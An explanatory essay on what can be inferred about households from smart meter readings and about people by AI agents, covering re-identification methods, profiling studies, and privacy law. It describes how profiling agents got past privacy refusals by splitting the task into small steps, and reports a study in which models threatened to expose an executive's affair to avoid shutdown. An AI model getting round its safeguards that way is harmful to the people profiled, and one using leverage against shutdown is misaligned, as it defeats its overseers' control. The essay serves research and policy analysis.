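Suppose a supplier's agent ran a much better detector on 10,000 customers to look for an illness that 2% of people have. The detector flags 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of healthy people unflagged (its specificity).

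| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged customers, or 15.5%, are ill. A flag multiplies the odds of illness by nine, but the starting odds are only 1 to 49. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98.2% for half the flags to be correct.

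A second flag, from running the detector on the next week's readings, would raise the probability of illness to 62% only if the detector's errors were independent from week to week. They probably aren't, because a nurse on night shifts whose electricity use resembles an ill person's this week is likely to show a similar pattern next week.

Auxiliary information can make a bigger difference. If the agent knows that a customer is in an age group where 20% have the illness, the same single flag raises the probability to 69%. Knowing more about the customer would make the agent's conclusion more reliable and more intrusive.

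Wrong conclusions can do as much damage as right ones. *Preventing Occupancy Detection From Smart Meters* (Chen, Kalra and colleagues) lists insurers, marketers, potential employers and governments among those who might want to know a household's routines. If an insurer raised premiums for all 1,160 customers the detector flagged, 980 would pay more because of an illness they did not have. They might never learn why, and so have no chance to correct the mistake.

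Measures of leakage such as mutual information don't capture this harm, because the insurer has learned nothing true about those 980 people. A defense that blurs the readings could make matters worse for them. It would reduce what the insurer could know, but if the insurer kept flagging customers, more of its flags would be wrong.

### When people want the inference

Some of these inferences are useful to the people they concern. Beckel and colleagues wanted to estimate household traits so that utilities could offer energy-saving programs suited to each home. During the recordings for *Private Memoirs*, somebody broke into one researcher's car, and his electricity trace showed exactly when the motion-activated carport light came on.

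Schirmer and Mporas mention proposals to use smart meters for health monitoring. For example, a woman with dementia who lives alone might normally boil a kettle by nine. If the kettle has not run by eleven, an agent could message her daughter. The meter is already in the house, so she does not need a camera or a wristband that she has to remember to wear. The agent compares her only with her own routine, so it does not have to diagnose anything.

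Most of the system's alarms would probably still be false, because on most days nothing is wrong. But here a false alarm leads only to a phone call, and the daughter can find out at once whether it was right. Missed emergencies are a more serious worry, because the family may visit less often if they trust the system. A fair test would therefore need real patients, and would have to count missed emergencies as well as false alarms.

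The service also needs data that a privacy defense would try to withhold. Half-hourly readings are too coarse to show when a kettle is used, and finer ones would reveal much else about the woman's day. The service would also have to link the readings to her.

### Putting a name to a load trace

Other uses of meter data do not require names, so companies often replace the customer's identity with a random number, called a pseudonym, before they share readings. Anyone trying to undo this has to find the name elsewhere. Wang and Tague, in *Non-Invasive User Tracking via Passive Sensing*, give an example from office buildings, where sensors count the people in each room without identifying them. A person alone in an office is probably the one listed for it in the staff directory. Wang and Tague combined such clues with people's earlier movements to reconstruct where individuals went.

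How often an attacker can re-identify customers from their electricity readings depends on what the attacker already knows. Martín-Abellán and Kröll cite a re-identification accuracy of 99% on public smart meter datasets, attributing it to a 2025 paper by Zaman and colleagues. *De-pseudonymization of Smart Metering Data* (Cleemput, Mustafa and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar figure, but it assumes the attacker is a supplier that holds every customer's exact monthly total under the customer's name, for billing, and every customer's half-hourly readings under a pseudonym. The supplier adds up each pseudonym's readings for the month and looks for the bill with the same total.

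In a public dataset of Irish meters, 6,282 homes had complete readings for August 2009, and 6,275 of them had a monthly total that no other home shared. The supplier could therefore name 99.89% of the homes after one month, and all of them after four. So many totals were unique because the readings were precise to a ten-thousandth of a kilowatt-hour. At that precision, a range of 1,000 kilowatt-hours contains ten million possible totals, so 6,282 homes spread evenly over it would produce only about two matching pairs on average. With totals in whole kilowatt-hours, there would be about a thousand possible values, and most homes would share theirs.

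The attack is also fragile. When Cleemput and colleagues left out one of the roughly 1,460 half-hourly readings in a month and counted it as zero, the share of homes matched correctly fell to 34%. Rounding each reading to the nearest 0.05 kilowatt-hours reduced it to 15%. But the attacker in these tests only sorted the bills and the traces by size and paired them in order, one month at a time. An attacker who compared a whole year of approximate totals under the same pseudonym would probably do much better.

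An attacker who knows a few of a home's individual readings can often single it out without a bill. In *Unique in the Smart Grid*, Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022) measured how many homes a short run of readings singles out in data from Enedis, which operates most of France's local electricity network. Five consecutive readings singled out more than 90% of homes in half-hourly data from about 2.5 million meters. In daily data from 25 million meters, three consecutive days were enough to do the same. Rounding protected homes much better in the half-hourly data than in the daily data. Seven half-hourly readings rounded to the nearest kilowatt singled out only about 0.5% of homes, but a week of daily totals rounded to the nearest kilowatt-hour still singled out about 40%, or ten million homes.

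These figures show how many homes an attacker could find with the right readings for the right dates, but not how easily the attacker could get those readings. *On the Effectiveness of Re-Identification Attacks and Local Differential Privacy-Based Solutions* (Kaya and Gursoy, 2023) therefore describes an attacker by the number of readings known and their precision. Voyez and colleagues point out that suppliers, smart-plug makers and online customer accounts may all hold relevant data. An agent that answers customers' emails might also come across such readings by accident. If a customer complained about three days of high use and quoted the readings, the agent could probably find that customer's home in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

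A utility can make this harder by giving each home a new pseudonym every week. An attacker who knows a few readings can then expose only one week of data, and no monthly total appears under a single pseudonym. To go further, the attacker first has to work out which weeks belong to the same home, using habits that persist. Early studies of this problem were small. For example, Buchmann, Böhm and colleagues (2012), in *Re-identification of Smart Meter data*, correctly matched 68% of households, but had only 36 to choose from.

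Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024), in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning*, tried it on a much larger scale with hourly data from EDF, a supplier in Britain. They trained a neural network to turn a week of readings into a list of 32 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Each training example had three weeks in it: two from the same home, a and b, and one from a different home, c. The network adjusted itself to reduce

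max(0, d(a, b) − d(a, c) + λ),

where d is the distance between two points and λ is a fixed margin. This is zero once the other home's week is farther away than the same home's week by at least λ. To link a new week, the attacker finds the closest point among the previous week's traces.

Among 5,139 homes, the closest point belonged to the right home 54.5% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the best earlier method. The network did almost as well, at 52.2%, on homes that were not in its training data, so an attacker could train it on other people's readings. With 67,309 homes to choose from, it was right 29.2% of the time. Adding gas readings raised accuracy among the 5,139 homes from 54.5% to 73.4%.

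Linking four weeks requires three correct matches in a row. Cretu and colleagues estimate the chance at 0.545³, or about 16%, compared with 0.3% for the earlier method. They treat the three matches as independent and every home as equally easy to link. But some households keep much more regular habits than others, and a household that the network links correctly once is more likely to be linked correctly again, so the true share of complete months is probably higher than 16%. Once the attacker has a complete month, they can compare its total with the bills.

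## What AI agents infer from the data they are given

Most of the methods described so far need somebody who can write a program or train a neural network. OpenMeter, a three-agent system that Martín-Abellán and Kröll built for utilities, lets employees with neither skill ask questions about meter data.

### OpenMeter

For each question, OpenMeter's planning agent selects the relevant entries from a glossary of metering terms and a set of rules for spotting anomalies. If a database query fails, the coding agent reads the error message and tries again. The interpretation agent, which writes the reply, states the retrieved values as facts but hedges its explanations with phrases such as "may indicate".

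Martín-Abellán and Kröll keep the agents on the utility's own machines and run the coding agent's programs in a closed environment, where the programs can read the database but cannot change it or connect to the network.

Neither measure limits what anyone concludes from the data. Suppose a supplier used OpenMeter on household readings, and an employee asked which homes had shown unusually low use all week. Without any data leaving the building, the coding agent would return a list of meters, and the interpretation agent, whose job is to explain anomalies, might add that the readings "may indicate" that the residents are away.

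The employee would also have found this out more easily than before. Martín-Abellán and Kröll expect such systems to cut the wait for an answer from hours to minutes, because staff will no longer need a database engineer. An engineer might have asked why a colleague wanted a list of empty homes, even though the engineer wasn't there to protect privacy.

OpenMeter still makes many mistakes. On 49 test questions, the best version returned the right values 42% of the time with a small model that runs on a single graphics card, and 55% with a much larger model in the cloud. However, human judges accepted 25 to 38% of the answers they reviewed that automatic scoring had rejected. A utility that keeps its data in-house by using the small model may get less reliable answers, and a faulty query about empty homes would return the wrong families.

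The test used 132 meters from an industrial partner, 74 of which recorded only voltage, and most of its questions were about data quality. It did not measure what the agents could infer about people. Evidence about that comes from agents that read other kinds of data.

### Clues in ordinary text

Research on this subject largely began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether language models could infer traits such as a writer's location, income and sex from their online comments. Earlier work on privacy and language models had mostly examined whether a model would repeat personal details from its training data.

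*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of the examples. A blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are a feature of driving in Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and the television series dates from the early 1990s. A language model can infer from these details that the writer is a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50, although the post states none of this.

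The model needs no training for the task because it already contains the auxiliary information. With an ordinary program, somebody would have to anticipate that hook turns matter.

### Photos, calendars and contacts

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested such inferences on people's own phones. They paid 465 adults in the United States to install an app called Priva-See and let it read their photos, contacts, calendars and current location. The app uploaded only ten photos from each phone, but it favored screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret".

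Two open models from the Llama family then analyzed the data, one reading the text and the other the photos. Their prompts covered sensitive topics such as politics, relationships and medical diagnoses. Next, a model selected the claims most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. The process took less than three minutes on average and gave each participant five claims to rate.

Participants rated 48.8% of the claims completely accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. About a quarter of all claims concerned location, 17% finances, 8.5% medical conditions and 4.5% religion. The system correctly told one participant that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and named the drug they took for it. It inferred that another belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints from a term in the organization names in the contact list.

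Radway and colleagues compare these results with an earlier finding that major data brokers got people's sex and age group right only 24.4% of the time. The comparison favors Priva-See because it could choose its five most promising claims, while the brokers had to answer a fixed question. Some of Priva-See's claims were also vague enough to fit many people. One described a suburban homeowner with a "moderate to high income" who probably had dependents. The researchers could have shown each participant some claims about somebody else to find out how much the phone data contributed.

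The models were already old, though, and the researchers limited computing time so that participants would not give up waiting. A company with a newer model and a person's whole photo library would probably do better.

Radway and colleagues sorted participants' explanations of what was wrong with the claims and with the reasoning the models gave for them. These were the most common problems.

| Problem | Share of inaccuracies | Example |
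|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about income | 33.3% | A participant described their income as "more middle class" |
| Wrong date or time | 18.7% | The participant was no longer involved in an activity |
| Wrong person | 11.9% | The participant's husband had the high income |
| Reliance on an incorrect fact | 10.3% | The address was in the city, not the suburbs |
| Wrong assumption about age, race or sex | 8.6% | The participant was younger than the stated age group |
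| Misread name or abbreviation | 4.5% | The model took the name of a test for a relationship |

The model probably made many of its income errors by assigning residents the average income of their neighborhood. The sample made this problem worse because 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population. The classifier reported to detect smoking from London meter readings had a similar weakness, since its labels were averages for marketing groups.

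Some of the claims were about people other than the phone's owner. About 24% concerned "the user or someone close to them", and nearly 10% concerned family or relationships. In one case the model inferred from photos of a person with a horse that the participant rode, but the photos showed the participant's daughter. The daughter had given no app permission to learn about her, and her parent could not really give it by tapping "allow" on a request for photos.

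Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate claims but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, so accuracy alone did not make them uneasy. When an accurate claim did make them uncomfortable, they usually said the subject was private.

### Three months of phone sensors

Priva-See took a single snapshot, whereas *SensorPersona* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 people for up to three months and collected 1,580 hours of data from their phones. The phones recorded sound, motion, location, network connections, steps, battery level and screen brightness. Yang and colleagues wanted to give personal assistants a description of their users that did not depend on what those users chose to say in a chat.

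The system first turns the signals into text. It looks up the phone's coordinates on a map and lists places within 100 meters. It also transcribes speech, noting the emotional tone and whether the speaker is the phone's owner. It then merges similar moments and has a language model describe the day as a series of dated episodes. The model then looks for lasting traits that several episodes support, such as "price-sensitive" or "frequent cross-border traveler". It accepts a physical habit only if the habit recurs, but can accept a preference or a fact about someone's identity on less evidence.

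Each trait has a weight, which depends on the number of supporting episodes, n, and the number of days since the latest one, d:

weight = n × e^(−d/30).

Suppose the system has recorded twelve visits to a clinic and inferred that the owner has a chronic illness. The weight starts at 12, then falls to 4.4 after 30 days without a visit and to 0.6 after 90 days. If the owner then goes back once, the weight immediately rises to 13. The system eventually deletes traits that get no new support, but until then a single episode can fully restore a trait. Keeping the dates still reduces the risk that the system will mistake a temporary circumstance for a permanent one.

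Participants wrote descriptions of themselves for comparison. SensorPersona's recall, the share of these self-reported traits it found, was up to 31.4% higher than that of competing methods. Participants rated its descriptions 4.35 out of 5 on average, and the eight who had recorded more than 100 hours rated them 4.53.

Some participants gave high ratings even though many of the inferred traits did not appear in their descriptions of themselves. Yang and colleagues think the system had found true traits that participants had left out, and some participants reported learning something about themselves. But people tend to accept flattering or general descriptions of their character. The study had 20 participants and no descriptions of strangers for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The lower ratings mostly came from recordings that were too short, sensors that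 participants had switched off, and mistakes about who was speaking.

Processing a day of data cost less than a dollar, and the app used an extra 0.3% of the phone's battery per hour. So neither cost nor battery life would stop a company from doing this continuously for anyone who had granted the permissions.

### What an agent's tools can learn

Other companies can also infer things about a user from the requests an agent sends them. If the agent often asks a map company for routes without stairs, and never for a journey on a Saturday, the company could guess that the user has a disability and observes the Sabbath. The company also holds this data legitimately, because it needs the requests to provide the routes.

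*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with 1,000 fictional users. Each user had 17 attributes, such as citizenship and religion, assigned in proportions based on population statistics. An agent used real tools from 25 servers to carry out four tasks for each user, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning, making 67,950 tool calls in total. A language model then had to guess all 17 attributes from some of the calls, without seeing the user's conversation with the agent.

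| What the model saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 18.0% |
| One task: tool names and order of calls only | 14.5% |
| One task: the same, plus the agent's requests | 27.7% |
| One task: everything, including the tools' replies | 26.3% |
| One task: only the calls to a single server | 24.2% |
| All four tasks, linked to the same user | 32.8% |

The requests contained most of the information. Adding the tools' replies did not improve the guesses, perhaps because a reply often lists options irrelevant to the user, such as hotels they never booked. Tool names alone led to worse guesses than no information at all. A company that runs a gateway between agents and many tools is best placed to make such guesses, since it can link a user's tasks.

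The averages understate what a tool provider could learn about some attributes. Four of the 17 attributes were identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and the model got only 35 of 16,000 right. Without them, its score for one complete task rises to about 34%, compared with at most 24% for guessing. It was right about citizenship 58% of the time and religion 50%. In a separate test, the model first picked out the attributes for which it saw evidence in the calls. It selected 17% of the attributes and got 46% of those right.

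Real users may be easier or harder to profile. The model that generated the tasks was given each user's full profile, so the tasks may contain more clues than real requests do. But a real user may give an agent hundreds of tasks rather than four.

The guesses were also cheap. Analyzing all 4,000 tasks cost $46, or just over a cent each, with the model that Duan and colleagues used for most tests. The most expensive model they tried cost 27 cents a task and was right only 1.5 percentage points more often.

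### Profiles from public sources

An outsider can build a profile of someone from the open web without permission to hold any private data. This differs from misuse of data by a legitimate holder, but the two problems overlap when an agent that holds private records can also search the web, because everything it finds there becomes auxiliary information for drawing inferences from those records.

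In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could name the people behind online accounts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, usernames and personal links, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

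These people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on a harder set. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and the agent was given 33 of them. The researchers judged that it correctly identified nine and misidentified two, though they could not fully verify the matches. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no name.

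The researchers also built a method for matching accounts in bulk. A language model summarizes each account, a search finds the candidates with the most similar summaries, and a model then compares the best candidates in detail. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were right, this linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. Without the detailed comparison, the share fell to 4.4%. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, the researchers extrapolate that the attack could still succeed in roughly 35 to 45% of cases with a million candidates.

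Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab and colleagues that language models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognize. Few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on each of a thousand strangers, but at up to $4 each, an agent could try to identify all of them for $4,000 or less. A supplier that deletes the names from its customer-service notes may therefore not have anonymized them, especially if the agent reading them can use a search engine.

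*Profiling for Pennies* tests how much an agent can learn about a person from their name and an employer or university. The agent searches, records what it finds and searches again for what is missing. It also looks for conclusions that no single page supports. For one volunteer, it combined the locations of weekday café visits, weekend posts from another city and restaurant reviews to infer the person's weekly journey, where their family lived and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer confirmed all three inferences.

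The main test covered 30 computer science researchers, who had agreed to take part.

| Method | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. It found about six times as many facts as the experts, but about seven of them were wrong. Researchers are unusually easy to profile because their publications and careers are online. But in a second test with 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, an agent using GPT-4.1 still found 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported.

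Chen, Zhang and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models to refuse tasks that invaded privacy. They tested it at four stages: scoring search results, extracting facts, updating the profile and drawing wider conclusions. The instruction blocked 6.88% of GPT-4o's attempts at the last stage and no other attempts by any of the four models, even though the researchers counted badly formatted answers as blocks.

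The likely reason is that each stage looks like clerical work, such as extracting facts about a person from a web page. When the researchers asked Google's research agent, which also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a whole profile, it refused every time. The same model refused only 3.3% of the time inside their own agent, which split the job into small steps. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but if a model refuses only when it can detect the purpose of the whole task, users can easily avoid the refusal by dividing the task.

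### How an agent differs from a meter attacker

A general-purpose language model does not need a separate method for each question, as an attacker using meter data usually does. The models in Priva-See inferred facts about religion, medication and betting without new training. A data holder therefore cannot list everything an agent might infer and protect each item, because the agent may ask a question that nobody has thought of.

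An agent can also search for information missing from the data it was given. A flat load trace cannot show whether a family is on holiday or in hospital, and an analyst with only the readings cannot tell. An agent with access to email, a calendar or a search engine can check, and each source it reads may be harmless by itself. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* searched systematically, using the gaps in each profile to decide what to look for next.

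Memory lets an agent carry these conclusions from one job to another. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, covers stored attributes such as immigration status, union membership, drug use and self-harm. The auditors look for them by reading the memory the product displays, asking the agent generally what it remembers, and asking about each attribute specifically. The questions are necessary because the displayed memory may be incomplete. Similarly, if a supplier deleted a customer's old readings, its agent could still remember what it had concluded from them.

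An agent can also act on what it learns, because it may already control an email account, a payment system or a home thermostat. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, tested what models would do with such access by putting Claude and models from other companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

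The researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such case in real use. The emails made the affair fairly plain, so the experiment shows little about how well models infer secrets. But the models had permission to read all the emails, and nobody had asked them to use the affair for anything.

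## Which inferences count as unauthorized

A supplier that wants to limit what its billing agent concludes about customers must first decide which conclusions to forbid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes "inference rights" a separate part of an agent's authority, alongside its rights to read data, use tools and take action. Somebody still has to decide which inferences to permit, and could base that decision on social norms, what customers say they accept, or the law.

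### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy means information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from. A patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but would lose some if the doctor told the patient's employer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, describes it as perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

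*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information flows).

| Parameter | Flow for billing | Flow to an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The household | The household |
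| Sender | The household, through its meter | The electricity supplier |
| Recipient | The electricity supplier | A home insurer |
| Information type | Energy used in each half hour | Energy used in each half hour |
| Transmission principle | For billing only | For a fee, without telling the household |

Most customers would accept the first flow and object to the second, although the data is identical. We therefore can't say whether meter data is private without filling in the other rows. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, argues that leaving out any of the five makes the judgment inconclusive.

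Comparing the parameters before and after a new technology is introduced can also show what it has altered. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera in a public place. People can see a passer-by looking at them but cannot see who is watching through a camera, even if, as the camera's defenders may argue, any passer-by could see the same things. Smart meters made a similar change. A household used to know when somebody read its meter, because that person came to the door.

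The norms come from custom, law and professional practice, and often no norms exist yet for new devices. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), a survey of which data flows people find acceptable from devices such as power meters, gives the example of toasters that start sending data to the cloud. Under the theory, one then judges the flow by the purposes and values of its setting. For electricity supply, those presumably include accurate bills and a reliable grid, but not selling insurance.

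The theory is harder to apply to a fact that nobody sent. In the billing example, the household sent its readings, and the agent inferred from them that the family was away. No information passed between parties when the agent made that inference. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, acknowledge that appropriate flows of data can lead to inappropriate ones through inference.

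One response is to treat the inferred fact as a new type of information and ask whether the household would have shared it. A family might tell its supplier about a holiday to explain a low bill, but probably not to help the supplier time its marketing. This test gives sensible answers, but applying it requires knowing what the agent has inferred.

Nissenbaum is more worried about raw signals, such as mouse clicks and bare location coordinates, which seem to have no meaning in any social setting and so fall under no setting's norms. Half-hourly energy use has a settled meaning because customers pay for it, but one-second readings mean much less to customers while revealing far more.

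Contextual integrity therefore works best when an agent passes a conclusion on, since that creates a new flow of information with an identifiable sender and recipient. It is less useful for deciding whether the agent may draw the conclusion at all.

### How 18 ChatGPT users judged inferences about themselves

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences drawn from their own conversations. The researchers built a tool that extracted facts from each person's exported chat history and had a language model draw inferences from those facts. For example, the model might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the user felt pressured to work while ill.

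The tool sorted its inferences into six categories, including identity, relationships and goals. Participants chose one from each, and the tool added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. One participant was missing one inference, so the total was 215.

Participants rated their comfort with the inferences at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and afterwards they reported feeling "interested" (4.33) much more than "upset" (1.67). Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

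Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they also found them surprising. Their average comfort was 1.74 for the 23 inferences they rated as both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for the 12 they rated as intrusive but unsurprising. People often accepted that they had typed the original messages, but had not expected the system to draw those conclusions from them.

Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. They were uncomfortable with 37 inferences, of which 15 were accurate, including one about gender identity, and 22 were inaccurate. A rule that covered only accurate inferences would have missed those 22.

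The next table gives participants' average comfort, out of 5, with three ways of using the inferences.

| Who would use the inference, and why | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Third-party apps, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

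Participants said they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems. With apps, they wanted to approve each action.

The survey paired each recipient with one use, so it cannot show whether participants objected to advertisers as recipients or to advertising as a use. About half found third-party apps too abstract to distinguish from advertisers. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and they judged the output of a research tool, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers. Their tolerance of the platform may not extend to electricity suppliers, because people choose to confide in a chatbot but can hardly avoid using electricity.

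The participants wanted different controls at different stages:

- **Generating.** They resisted inferences from material they had supplied only for a task. One had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the tool listed acting as a personal interest. The researchers suggest showing users each new inference with the messages behind it, so that they can accept or reject it.
- **Retaining.** They wanted to correct false inferences, restrict the use of true ones, and have temporary ones expire.
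- **Transmitting.** They wanted to approve each recipient and purpose separately.

A single opt-out switch would give them none of this. But the researchers warn that constant requests for permission could overwhelm users, and an agent that draws hundreds of conclusions a day would make that worse.

### Rules about purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from processing it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. A related principle, data minimization, limits how much data they may collect for each purpose.

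"Processing" covers almost any operation on personal data. An agent that infers from electricity readings that a house is empty is processing those readings, even if it tells nobody. Purpose limitation can therefore apply as soon as an agent draws a conclusion, before there is any new flow of information to assess under contextual integrity.

Suppose an energy supplier in the EU collected half-hourly meter readings for billing. Its agent is still working on billing if it tries to explain a low bill by considering whether the family is away. But if the supplier wants to use the same conclusion to sell a holiday tariff, it needs the customer's consent, a specific law that allows the reuse, or a good argument that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

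The GDPR's factors for judging compatibility include the link between the two purposes, the relationship between the organization and the person, the nature of the data, the possible consequences, and safeguards such as encryption. In this case the link is weak, customers would probably not expect the reuse, and the consequences could be serious if a list of empty homes leaked. The supplier would be wise to ask for consent.

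Inferences for research and statistics are less restricted. The supplier could estimate how many homes are empty in August, provided it had proper safeguards and did not use the results to make decisions about particular customers.

Purpose limitation suits agents better than a permission check because it depends on what the agent is doing with the data. Its weakness is that the organization writes the purpose. The law requires purposes to be specific, but a company may still try to state one as broad as "improving our services", which could cover almost any inference. A regulator would also need to know why an agent drew a conclusion, and the agent's records may not show that.

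### Rules about sensitive data

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data on health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Organizations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Income and occupancy are not among these categories, though many people would consider them private.

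In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided whether this protection covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the country's ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations named the official's spouse or partner, so readers could often deduce the official's sexual orientation.

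The GDPR restricts data "revealing" a person's political opinions or religion, and data "concerning" their health or sexual orientation. The word "concerning" seems to require a closer connection. The CJEU rejected that distinction in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). It noted that the GDPR itself defines health data as data that reveals someone's state of health, and that a narrow reading would undermine the law's aim of strong protection. Publishing the names therefore counted as processing special-category data.

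Later rulings extended the principle. In a case about Meta, the Court held that browsing data can be sensitive even if the company did not intend to collect sensitive data and even if what the data suggests is false, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*. In 2024, it held that online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell are health data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*.

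The Court did not adopt the higher bar proposed by its Advocate General, who advises the judges, as HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* explains. He proposed asking whether someone could infer the customer's health "with a certain degree of certainty". He pointed out that people buy non-prescription medicines for others, or to keep in a cupboard. A court in Wiesbaden, Germany, has since relied on *Lindenapotheke* in a dispute about shopping-cart data. It rejected a regulator's view that the stricter rules apply only when a company intends to reveal something about health or sex life, according to PPC Land's *German court finds shopping cart data may qualify as sensitive under GDPR*.

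If these rulings applied to electricity, a supplier's flag marking a customer as ill would count as health data even if the flag was wrong. It is less clear whether the meter readings themselves would count. They can suggest that someone is awake every night, and illness is one possible reason. If a mere possibility were enough, suppliers might need explicit consent or another exception just to send a bill. The Court's cases do not settle this, because they involved much closer links, between a partner's name and sexual orientation or between a medicine and illness.

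Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator takes a different approach. According to Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data?*, the test in the regulator's guidance is whether the organization intends to make a sensitive inference or to treat someone differently because of one. This test excludes a supplier that only wants to calculate bills, but it fits agents less well, because an agent may infer an illness while explaining a bill without anyone at the supplier intending it.

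The EU came close to narrowing its own rule in 2025. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws, limited special-category data to information that "directly revealed" a sensitive fact, according to the privacy association IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Under that wording, a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not, as Digital Watch explains in *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*.

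The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published that November. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025) in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The Commission also wanted the GDPR to state that data is not necessarily personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. A company that received meter load traces under pseudonyms might then have argued that the law did not apply to it, despite the evidence that attackers can often link such traces to homes.

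The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They kept the existing definition of personal data but would allow some uses of sensitive data, with safeguards, for training AI and for biometric verification, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations on a final text could begin. The broad rule from the 2022 judgment stands until the institutions agree on that text.

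### Bans on particular inferences

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans companies from using AI for certain inferences, even when they have permission to hold the data. Two of these bans, in force since February 2025, concern conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving.

The first ban covers inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The second covers sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

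Because the bans cover only biometric data, they leave a large gap for language-model agents. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans treat the way a person types as biometric, but not the content of what they write. An employer therefore may not use AI to infer an employee's mood from her typing rhythm, but the ban does not apply if its agent concludes from the words in her emails that she is depressed. The GDPR's rules on health data do apply in that case. Meter readings probably fall outside both bans too, since they describe a household's appliances and not anybody's body or movements.

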